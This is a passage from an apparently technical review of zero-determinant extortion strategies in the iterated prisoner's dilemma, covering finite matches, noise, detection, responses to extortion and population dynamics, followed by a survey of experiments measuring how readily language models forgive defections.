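|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Defect | 4.03 | 1.46 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Cooperate | 3.56 | 2.17 | 2.2 |
| 100 | Defect | 3.76 | 1.86 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Cooperate | 3.71 | 1.93 | 2.9 |
| Endless | Either | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.0 |

In a ten-round experiment, a program with a nominal χ of 3 may take a surplus more than six times the responder's or only about twice the responder's, depending on a single move. The choice of φ makes no difference to the relation in an endless game, but in a finite one the largest allowed value, 1/13, halves the possible error. Splitting the play into separate matches increases the possible error, because each match begins with a new opening move. Ten matches of ten rounds can be off by a total of 260 points, compared with 26 for one match of a hundred rounds.

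These results concern expected scores, which are averages over many repeats of the match. A single match varies much more. Against a responder who always cooperates, the calculated standard deviation of the average balance is about 10.2/√T, or roughly 1.0 at 100 rounds, which is about four times the bound of 0.26. The ratio of surpluses would fall between 2.1 and 4.6 in about two thirds of such matches and further from 3 in the rest, so one match that ends with a ratio of 2 does not show that the relation fails against a model. When Ueda checked the corresponding bound for an equalizer numerically, he averaged a million simulated games.

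### Matches that can end at any time

Now suppose that another round follows with probability δ. A later round counts for less because the players may never reach it. The short proof still works if the later rounds get correspondingly smaller weights, and the opening move no longer drops out. For each of the four outcomes, the player now needs

δ × (probability of cooperating next) + (1 − δ) × p₀ = the value from the endless game

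where p₀ is the probability of cooperating in the opening round. After mutual defection, an extortioner's value from the endless game is 0. Neither term on the left can be negative, so both must be zero. The extortioner therefore has to open with defection and never cooperate after mutual defection. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derive this condition and note that it agrees with the earlier analysis by Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*

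Against a constant defector, the relation requires both surpluses to be zero, but an extortioner that opens by cooperating loses a point and gives the defector four extra. This opening affects the averages in a match that is likely to end soon, but not in an endless game.

With p₀ = 0, the extortioner just divides its other probabilities by δ. For χ = 3 they become

p_CC = (1 − 4φ)/δ, p_CD = (1 − 13φ)/δ, p_DC = 7φ/δ

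p_CC can't exceed 1, so φ must be at least (1 − δ)/4. p_CD can't be negative, so φ must be at most 1/13. Both bounds can hold only if (1 − δ)/4 ≤ 1/13, so δ must be at least 9/13, about 0.69. Keeping p_DC at or below 1 requires only δ ≥ 7/11. The general formulas of Ichinose and Masuda and of Dimou and McAvoy also give 9/13.

For other extortion factors, the same steps give a minimum δ of (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

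| χ | Minimum δ | Average length of match at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 1 | Endless |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 7 rounds |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.5 rounds |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3.25 rounds |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.3 rounds |
| Limit of very large χ | 0.50 | 2 rounds |

Greedier demands can be enforced in shorter matches than modest ones, because the extortioner opens by defecting. If the responder cooperates in that round, the extortioner gets more than its share and has to make up for it later. At χ = 3, the opening creates a balance of +7, and each round of mutual cooperation takes off 4. At χ = 1.1, the opening creates a balance of +5.1, but each round of mutual cooperation takes off only 0.2, so the match will probably end before the balance is cleared. Dimou and McAvoy prove for symmetric games in general that an exactly equal split is never enforceable in a match that is certain to end eventually, so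 even tit-for-tat guarantees equal scores only in an endless game.

Some experiments with language models are close to these limits. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* told its models that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner could then barely enforce χ = 3 and could not enforce χ = 2. Its probabilities of cooperating would have to be very close to (0; 0.99, 0, 0.77, 0), which looks like a tit-for-tat player that opens with defection and is slow to return to cooperation. At δ = 0.99, by contrast, the probabilities are only one per cent higher than in the endless game.

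### Mistakes and misread moves

The relation still holds if the responder makes mistakes. A responder that sometimes presses the wrong button or misreads its log is playing a different strategy, and the proof covers every strategy the responder could use.

The extortioner's own mistakes do disrupt extortion, which depends on never cooperating after mutual defection. Suppose the extortioner in the χ = 3 example makes the opposite of its intended move one per cent of the time. Without mistakes, it and a constant defector would each get 1 point per round. With them, the extortioner occasionally cooperates by accident, and after being exploited it cooperates again half the time. The defector ends up with about 1.08 points per round and the extortioner with 0.98. Against a responder who always cooperates, the deviation is smaller, with a ratio of surpluses of about 3.08 instead of 3. Unlike the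 deviation caused by a short match, these deviations remain however long the players continue.

An extortioner that knows its error rate can adjust its probabilities so that the players' scores fall on an exact line again, though not the original one. With one per cent errors and φ = 1/26, the extortioner can still gain three points for every one the responder gains. But the players' scores are now equal at 1.13 instead of 1, so the extortioner scores less than the responder if the responder drives the scores below 1.13.

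This agrees with the general finding of *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) that even a little noise prevents a ZD player from guaranteeing itself more than the opponent. The player can still use "weak extortion", in which any increase in its own score exceeds the opponent's increase by a fixed percentage, but the conditions for this get stricter as the noise increases. It can also still fix the opponent's score, but with less control.

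In experiments with language models, a program usually plays the extortioner and makes no mistakes in its moves. A likelier error is that the script misreads the model's reply. If the script awards points for the move it recorded and passes the same record to the extortioner, the linear relation between the recorded scores still holds, though the scores may be poor evidence of what the model intended. A misreading affects the relation only if the extortioner responds to one version of the move and the script awards points for another.

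### What a log does change

The log can affect where on the line the players end up, because a responder who works out from it that the other player is an extortioner can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson note that refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not revise it.

A log or prompt that gives the round number also lets the responder prepare for a known last round. Backward induction undermines cooperation in every round between two calculating players, but against a fixed extortioner it affects only the last few. For χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the responder does best by cooperating until two rounds remain and then defecting twice. In every earlier round, cooperating still raises the chance that the extortioner will cooperate later, because the extortioner's rule doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. In a ten-round match, the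 two defections earn the responder only about 2 extra points.

If the log continues from one match to the next, a model's reaction to one opponent can also carry over to another. A model that has just met an extortioner may open its next match with defection. If the new opponent is another extortioner that opens the same way, both will score 1 point per round until the model tries cooperating. If the new opponent is a cooperative player, it will lose points because of how the previous opponent played. In either case, an experimenter who treats the matches as independent will misjudge how the model responds to its current opponent.

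### Recognising an extortioner from its moves

Knight and colleagues developed a way to detect extortion from the record of play alone. It has three steps:

- Count how often the suspect cooperated after each of the four outcomes, which gives a measured p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD.
- Find the extortion formula that comes closest to these four numbers. The fit gives a measured χ.
- Add up the squares of the remaining differences. A small sum together with a χ above 1 suggests extortion.

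Both parts of the last condition are necessary. Win-stay lose-shift has a fitted χ of 16, but its sum of squares is 1.24, so it is far from extortionate. A constant defector has a sum of squares of 0.06, but its fitted χ is negative.

The method is very accurate with enough data. Each validation match ran for 2,000 rounds and was repeated 60 times. In the larger tournament, extortioners with true χ values of 2, 3, 4 and 10 had measured values of 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 and 10.01.

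Short records are much less reliable. Knight and colleagues print a 20-round match between the χ = 2 extortioner (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) and a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. The extortioner cooperated after 2 of 2 rounds of mutual cooperation, 1 of 5 in which it was exploited, 3 of 8 in which it exploited the other player and 0 of 4 rounds of mutual defection. These frequencies fail the exact test for extortion. The fitting method gives a χ of 1.94, which is close to the true value partly by luck. If the extortioner had defected after one of the two rounds of mutual cooperation, the fitted χ would have been about 10, with an even smaller sum of squares. A model with a log of 20 rounds could therefore reasonably suspect that it is facing an extortioner but have little idea how much the extortioner is demanding.

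How much a responder can learn also depends on its own moves. If it always cooperates, it never sees how the other player reacts to being exploited or to mutual defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the other player's overall rate of cooperation. For an extortioner, that rate is far too high an estimate of p_DD, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, because an extortioner refuses to cooperate then.

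## Theory: how a player can answer an extortioner

The extortioner forces the two players' average scores onto a line, and the responder's play determines where on it they fall. The responder can cooperate fully, which brings both scores to the top of the line, or refuse to cooperate, which keeps them at the bottom. It can also commit to a rule that makes extortion less profitable than fair play. The best response depends mostly on whether the extortioner can change its strategy.

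### Compliance

Press and Dyson's "evolutionary player" makes small changes to its four probabilities and keeps those that raise its own average. Reinforcement learning does something similar when it adjusts a language model's weights to earn the model more points.

Press and Dyson simulated such a player ten times against an extortioner with χ = 5, varying how easily each of the four probabilities could change. Each run started from constant defection, where both score 1, and ended at the highest scores the line allows, about 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the player. The player's learning raised its own score by 0.59 points per round and the extortioner's by 2.94, though the extortioner never changed its strategy.

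The simulations left open whether some learners might get stuck partway, at a strategy that no small change improves. Chen and Zinger (2014) proved in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* that this can't happen. They showed that a smooth path always leads to the maximum scores if the responder's score keeps rising along it and the path doesn't stop while an improvement is still available. This is because raising any of the responder's four probabilities of cooperating never lowers its score against an extortioner, so there are no local peaks below the maximum.

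To show this, Chen and Zinger wrote the effect of changing one probability as a product of factors, each linear in each of the other three probabilities. A factor therefore takes its extreme values when each of those three is 0 or 1, which leaves eight cases to check per factor. The same result holds for every ZD strategy that makes the two scores rise together, including the generous ones.

The learner only has to cooperate after mutual cooperation and after being exploited, not unconditionally. Once it starts cooperating, it never stops, so its response to its own defections no longer matters.

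The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly how each small change in its strategy affects its long-run average score. A real learner has to estimate this from play. If a player that always defects against the χ = 5 extortioner starts cooperating 1 per cent of the time after a round of mutual defection, it gains only about 0.007 points per round.

The proof also assumes that T + S is greater than 2P, which means that two players who take turns exploiting each other do better than two who always defect. This is true of the usual payoffs (5 against 2), but not of every prisoner's dilemma. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, Press and Dyson's formula for the first step gives a loss for every χ, so an evolutionary player that started from constant defection would stay there.

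### Refusal and the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but a reputation for rejecting low offers can bring better ones.

Press and Dyson argue that extortion becomes an ultimatum game when the responder has a "theory of mind", meaning that it sees the extortioner as a player that has its own strategy and might change it in reaction to the responder's moves. The extortioner's choice of χ is then a proposal. The responder can accept it by cooperating or reject it by always defecting, which leaves both players with no surplus. If the extortioner notices that the responder isn't becoming more cooperative, it can lower χ, perhaps to 1.

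A responder who refuses loses points at first and recovers them only if better terms follow and last long enough. The table compares refusal with full cooperation, assuming the extortioner eventually gives in and offers an equal split.

| χ | Responder's loss per round of refusal | Extortioner's loss per round of refusal | Rounds of equal split needed to repay one round of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
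| 2 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.94 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.13 | 0.19 |

The last column is 5/[3(χ − 1)], so the greedier the demand, the sooner a player recovers what it loses by refusing. After twenty rounds of refusal, this takes four rounds of equal split at χ = 10 but more than thirty at χ = 2.

All of this depends on the extortioner being able to change, because the responder only loses points by refusing a fixed one. But the responder may not know which kind it faces, and a few rounds of refusal might be a reasonable way to find out. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* that people often refuse even when it costs them money.

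A learning rule can also include something like refusal. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares "selfish" learners, who accept a change of strategy only if it raises their own score, with learners who care about efficiency and fairness. The second kind mostly accept changes that raise the two players' total when the scores are close, and put more weight on narrowing the gap as it widens.

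McAvoy and colleagues tried these rules in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up some points so that the other player gains more. When cooperators gave up 1 point and the other player gained 2, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of the two, most pairs cooperated. The fairness-minded learner would start to cooperate conditionally, which made cooperation profitable for the selfish learner too.

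Against a fixed extortioner, a learner following the fairness-minded rule would probably stop short of full cooperation. The gap between the scores is χ − 1 times the responder's surplus, so it widens as the responder cooperates more. If the extortioner never changed, this learner would then earn less than a selfish one.

### Unbending strategies

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) reverses Press and Dyson's setup by fixing the responder's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. It calls a responder's strategy "unbending" if raising χ lowers the extortioner's score against it, regardless of the scaling factor φ. An extortioner that tries to maximize its own score against such a strategy has a reason to keep lowering χ towards 1.

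One of their examples is the generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which falls short of the cooperative payoff by twice as much as its opponent does. When it meets an extortioner, each player enforces its own linear relation between the two scores, and the scores settle where the two lines cross. The table gives the result.

| χ | Extortioner's score against constant cooperation | Extortioner's score against the generous strategy | Generous player's score |
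|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

The generous player always earns less than the extortioner, but the extortioner would have earned more by not extorting. If the extortioner never adjusts, the generous player earns less by refusing to give in. At χ = 3 it gets 1.40, whereas full cooperation would have earned it 1.91 and constant defection only 1.

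Chen and Fu found several classes of unbending strategies. One contains every ZD strategy with a factor above 1 whose baseline, the score it earns against its own copy, is above the payoff for mutual defection. Another includes the PSO Gambler, (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which an optimization program had found for the usual payoffs. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after the opponent exploits it, but never after it exploits the opponent. An extortioner with χ = 2 gets only 2.0 against the Gambler, which gets 1.5.

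Some well-known strategies don't reward an extortioner for demanding slightly less. Tit-for-tat holds an extortioner to 1 point per round at every χ above 1. Win-stay lose-shift even rewards an extortioner for demanding more, at least with the usual payoffs. By calculation, the extortioner's average against win-stay lose-shift rises from 2 towards 2.67 points per round as χ increases.

With the payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −3 from above, win-stay lose-shift is unbending and outscores the extortioner. At χ = 2, it averages about −0.23 and the extortioner about −0.45. The linear relation still holds, but both surpluses are negative, so the extortioner loses twice as much as the responder.

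An unbending strategy doesn't guarantee a fair result against every learner. In the donation game, Chen and Fu also studied learners that could use any strategy based on the opponent's last move. Against some unbending strategies, including some like the Gambler, the learners ended up either cooperating or always defecting, depending on where they started, but the unbending ZD strategies always led them to cooperate. Chen and Fu acknowledge that players may find it hard to recognise extortion during a game, and may give up resisting too soon.

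### Partners and rivals

A player can also use a partner strategy, which holds every opponent to the cooperative payoff or less. The player then doesn't need to work out first whether the opponent is an extortioner. In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe and colleagues contrasted partners with rival strategies, which they called "competitive" and which never earn less than the opponent. Extortioners and constant defectors are rivals.

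Akin worked out exactly which memory-one strategies are partners in an endless game. With the usual payoffs, the condition follows from the lemma behind the short proof of Press and Dyson's theorem. Let f be p_CD, the chance that the player forgives being exploited. A partner must open with cooperation and always cooperate after mutual cooperation, so p_CC = 1. The lemma then reduces to

(1 − f)·V_CD = p_DC·V_DC + p_DD·V_DD

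where each V is the share of rounds with that outcome. The opponent gets 2 points more than the cooperative payoff when it exploits the player, 3 less when the player exploits it, and 2 less when both defect. Its average y therefore satisfies

y − 3 = 2V_CD − 3V_DC − 2V_DD

Multiplying by 1 − f and substituting from the lemma gives

(1 − f)(y − 3) = [2p_DC − 3(1 − f)]·V_DC + 2[p_DD − (1 − f)]·V_DD

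If neither bracket is positive, the opponent can't average more than 3. If either is positive, some opponent can. Provided f is below 1, the player is a partner exactly when

(2/3)·p_DC ≤ 1 − f and p_DD ≤ 1 − f

These conditions match Akin's general ones, in which the factors are (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 and (T − R)/(R − P) = 1. They hold however much of the game the opponent remembers. If both inequalities are strict, an opponent can get 3 only if the player also gets 3.

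Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated, and it forgives the opponent's defections with probability q. The first condition becomes 2/3 ≤ 1 − q, so q can be at most 1/3, the same limit as in the earlier calculation with an alternating opponent. The second condition only requires q to be at most 1/2.

| Strategy | 1 − f | (2/3)·p_DC | p_DD | Partner? |
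|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 1 | Only just |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | Only just |
| PSO Gambler | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 | Yes |

The two borderline strategies let a constant defector earn exactly 3. The Gambler is still a partner even though it forgives exploitation far more than a third of the time, because it is slow to cooperate again after its own defections. The limit of one third therefore applies only to generous tit-for-tat.

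Testing a player only against constant defection can also miss a weakness. If q is 0.4, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.1, although a constant defector averages only 2.6. According to Akin, two opponents are enough to test a memory-one player that always cooperates after mutual cooperation and has f below 1. One always defects, and the other defects only after mutual cooperation. If the player isn't a partner, at least one of them will average more than 3.

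A player that responds to several past rounds needs a larger set of tests. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that this set is still finite for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last n moves.

A rival must exploit its opponent at least as often as the opponent exploits it, because its average payoff minus the opponent's is 5(V_DC − V_CD). A rival can therefore never cooperate after mutual defection, since a constant defector would exploit that cooperation. By the lemma, a player with p_DD = 0 is a rival if p_CD + p_DC is at most 1 and p_CD is below 1. Extortioners meet these conditions, as does tit-for-tat, which is both a partner and a rival in an endless game without mistakes.

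Mistakes make it much harder to be both, because the player must forgive an accidental defection without letting a deliberate defector get ahead. Murase and Baek searched for deterministic strategies, whose probabilities of cooperating are all 0 or 1, that manage this when mistakes are rare. None of the 16 strategies that remember one round works, and only 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. About 7 trillion of those that remember three rounds work, which is fewer than one in a million.

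One of these, CAPRI, maintains mutual cooperation and punishes a single defection once. If it defects by mistake, it accepts one punishment and keeps cooperating. It helps restore cooperation when either player cooperates after a spell of mutual defection. In all other situations it defects.

### Extortion and generosity in populations

Extortioners do badly in most populations because they earn only 1 point per round from each other, as neither cooperates after mutual defection. Generous players have the opposite problem, since they lose to extortioners but do well with each other. Take an extortioner with χ = 2 and the generous strategy from the section on unbending strategies:

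| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner earns** | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| **Generous player earns** | 1.67 | 3.00 |

The generous player scores less than the extortioner whenever the two meet. But it earns 0.67 more than an extortioner would against either kind of opponent, so in a large population generous players have the higher average score whatever the mix. Players don't meet themselves, which affects the result in a very small population. With one player of each kind, the extortioner wins, and by calculation the generous players have the higher average only if the population has more than three members. Chen and Fu get a similar threshold for the Gambler, which natural selection favours over a χ = 2 extortioner in populations of three or more.

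*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) made the same point with an equalizer that fixes the opponent's score at 2. The equalizer averages about 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, so it wins every match. But it also holds its own copies to 2, while players using win-stay lose-shift earn 3 from each other. In their model, win-stay lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting mix.

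Mutation also makes ZD strategies hard to sustain, because a small random change usually turns one into a non-ZD strategy. Adami and Hintze started with a population of 1,024 equalizer players and let their probabilities of cooperating mutate. The population evolved towards a forgiving strategy that cooperates after 42 per cent of rounds of mutual defection. Without mutation, the equalizer would have beaten that strategy.

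A player can also be too generous. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if natural selection never helps a newcomer replace it. In the donation game with weak selection, a ZD strategy is robust only if it is generous and its factor (its own shortfall divided by its opponent's) is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1), where N is the population size. This limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. More generous players are vulnerable to newcomers that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else.

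Extortion can nevertheless help a population become cooperative. Constant defectors exploit players who cooperate unconditionally, so unconditional cooperators can't spread among them. An extortioner earns 1 against a constant defector, the same as defectors earn from each other, so extortioners can become common by chance. More cooperative players can then spread, because extortioners reward cooperation and constant defectors don't. Hilbe and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* by running simulations in which no player could adopt a strategy close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and in large populations cooperation almost never started.

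Extortion can also last when some players have more strategic power than others. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortionate strategies readily emerged under this condition, both in a model and in an experiment with people.

Extortioners could also avoid their losses against each other by recognising other extortioners, cooperating with them and extorting everyone else. They might recognise each other by a visible mark or by the moves an opponent makes. Adami and Hintze found that such players can resist replacement, but they expect the advantage to be brief because other players would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

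## Observed play: how readily language models forgive

In most experiments so far, language models play against simple programs or one another, and researchers count how often a model cooperates after the other player has defected. The reported rates range from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent, depending on the model, its opponents, the prompt and the definition of forgiveness. None of these studies reports how a model fared against an extortioner.

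### Random opponents

Early experimenters often ran games of ten rounds or fewer and assumed that the model could follow the log. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) checked whether Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could do so. They ran each 100-round game 100 times. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, regardless of what the model did, and they varied this probability from 0 to 1 between games.

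The researchers tested whether the models could read the log by quizzing them during three of these long games on the rules, who had played what in a given round, and the totals so far. The models answered most questions with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. With an early version of the prompt, Llama 2 had to add up the scores itself and did badly. Its answers were nearly perfect once the researchers included the totals in the prompt.

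A model that can answer questions about its log may still play badly. Against a constant defector, Llama 2 took five to ten rounds to settle on defection. If it could see the whole log, it then gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating almost all the time after round 50, a change that a ten-round game would not have shown. With a log of only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting, so Fontana and colleagues used that length in their main experiment.

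The forgiveness score goes up when the model cooperates after the opponent defects, and down when the opponent returns to cooperating but the model keeps defecting. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and slow to retaliate when the opponent defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 rarely forgave, and it cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds against any opponent that ever defected.

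Forgiving a random opponent lowers a player's score. If the opponent defects in 20 per cent of rounds, a player who always cooperates averages 2.4 points at the usual payoffs, while one who always defects averages 4.2. The opponent of the constant cooperator averages 3.4, which is more than the 3 points per round that mutual cooperation gives. The opponent gets above 3 only if the player cooperates in more than 87.5 per cent of rounds. Llama 2 may have cooperated that often, because its play against mostly cooperative opponents resembled unconditional cooperation more than any other strategy the researchers compared it with.

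### An opponent who defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in GPT-4. They used ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, and tested forgiveness by checking whether the model ever cooperated again after a defection. Against an opponent that defected only in the first round, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine.

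GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions of the game, which changed the labels of the moves, the order of the options or the units of the payoffs, added a cover story, or lasted longer. It started cooperating again when told that the other player might make mistakes.

GPT-4 scored 90 points by refusing to forgive, compared with 80 for ten rounds of mutual cooperation, because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. It never defected against a program that always cooperated, even though defecting in every round would have earned it 100 points.

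In these games, Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds against a constant defector and scored nothing. In Fontana and colleagues' games, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. The prompts and payoffs differed, so we can't judge from one experiment how exploitable a model is in general.

### Tournaments with classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with the usual payoffs. In six of them, the 24 players were two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. None of the ten was extortionate. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies for the next phase. The prompt included a log of up to 20 rounds and the chance that the match would end after each round.

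The seventh tournament was mostly between language models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a random player and a program that guesses which strategy its opponent is using.

Payne and Alloui-Cros report how often each model cooperated after each of the four outcomes. The table gives the two rates that count as forgiveness, for tournaments with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The last column gives the calculated average payoff for a constant defector in a long game if the model followed those rates as a fixed rule.

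| Model | Opponents | Cooperated after the opponent exploited it | Cooperated after mutual defection | Constant defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly classic strategies | 3.4% | 8.3% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly models | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mostly classic strategies | 15.5% | 8.9% | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mostly models | 47.3% | 16.3% | 1.94 |
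| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly models | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.06 |

Claude 3 Haiku is the only model that would let a constant defector do slightly better than mutual cooperation. The best possible opponent would average about 3.09 against Claude's cooperation rates. Claude itself would average only about 0.49 against the constant defector. Despite its forgiveness, Claude grew from four copies to five in the tournament, while GPT-4o-mini fell from four to three and Gemini rose to six.

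GPT-4o-mini forgave exploitation three times as often among other models as among classic strategies, even though the chance of the match ending was the same. A model's forgiveness rate therefore depends partly on its opponents. For example, if a model forgives a rare defection but not a long run of them, its average rate depends on how often it meets each.

### What eliminated the OpenAI model

GPT-4o-mini did worst when each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. It cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves and was extinct by the third phase. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 per cent and finished with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the OpenAI models' cooperativeness was catastrophic in hostile conditions.

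GPT-4o-mini lost because it opened with cooperation against players who opened with defection. Three quarters of these matches lasted a single round, so the result depended almost entirely on the opening move. Forgiveness had little effect. Judging from the reported figures, GPT-4o-mini had only about six chances to respond after an opponent exploited it, and it retaliated in five of them.

The result is also a poor measure of how much GPT-4o-mini lost. It averaged 2.17 points per move to Gemini's 2.21, but the rule for adding copies magnifies differences by squaring each strategy's score relative to the average. In longer matches, with a 10 per cent chance of ending, cooperativeness did no such harm. GPT-4o-mini grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. Each of these tournaments ran only once, so small changes in the number of copies may be luck.

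### The reasons models give

The models also wrote a short reason for each move, almost 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. About three quarters of those referred to the opponent's behaviour or likely strategy. However, one classifier required an explicit guess at the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any mention of the opponent's past moves.

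Such reasoning can go wrong, as it did in the fourth round of a match against generous tit-for-tat. Gemini noted that the other player had defected twice and cooperated once. It then defected, partly because "the opponent seems likely to defect as well". Generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection, so both of its defections must have been replies to Gemini's own. Gemini treated them as evidence that the opponent was inclined to defect.

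### A field of 240 strategies

For *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, three Microsoft researchers entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and each pairing met 20 times. The researchers conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were nice, ready to retaliate and generous.

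A collection of that size probably includes extortioners, since Knight and colleagues' field of 204 did, but the researchers give no results against extortioners. They define forgiveness as the share of the opponent's defections that a player answers with cooperation. They report this figure for 13 classical strategies but for none of the language models.

In a second experiment, the opponent changed strategy partway through the match. The paper contradicts itself on whether models or people adapted faster. In the abstract, the researchers describe the models as "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability", and in the results the models take 3.7 rounds to adapt and people take 5.4, though only ten people took part. But in the introduction, the researchers write that models adapt more slowly than people.

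Other figures are just as hard to use. The models supposedly cooperated in 81.4 per cent of moves against fixed strategies and earned a payoff of 4.25. If 4.25 is an average per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37.

The measure of adaptation is also a poor guide to exploitability, because it counts the rounds a player takes to "recover" after the opponent switches. When the opponent switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20 per cent and then slowly climbed back. A player that returns to cooperating while its opponent is still defecting is easier to exploit.

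### Twenty-five models in 2026

The broadest recent survey is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. His cooperation figures combine ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the rest are group games, such as one in which players contribute to a shared fund. He defines forgiveness as cooperating in the round after an opponent defected, regardless of the model's own previous move.

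| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Cooperative models are not necessarily forgiving. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most overall but rarely after a defection, which makes its play close to tit-for-tat. Ministral 14B forgave most often, at 24.1 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this by defecting, but the model cooperated so seldom that there was little to gain.

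Claude no longer looks like the forgiving model. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured the two components of Affonso's forgiveness rate separately for Claude 3 Haiku, at 39.7 and 62.6 per cent, so its combined rate would have been between those figures. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave 5.1 per cent of defections. The games and opponents differ, but GPT-4o-mini was in both studies, and its rate of 18.3 per cent in Affonso's games is within the range of its earlier results.

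Cooperation also fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. These trends cannot safely be extended to other models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7 per cent against 56.2).

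The range of 1.5 to 71.5 per cent combines results from two experimental designs. GPT-5 Nano and 15 other mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed programs, with five trials of each pairing. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only the programs, with one trial each. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if it meets more defectors, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5 Nano's low rate is probably genuine, since it hardly cooperated even with cooperative opponents. The company trends above for small models come from a single design.

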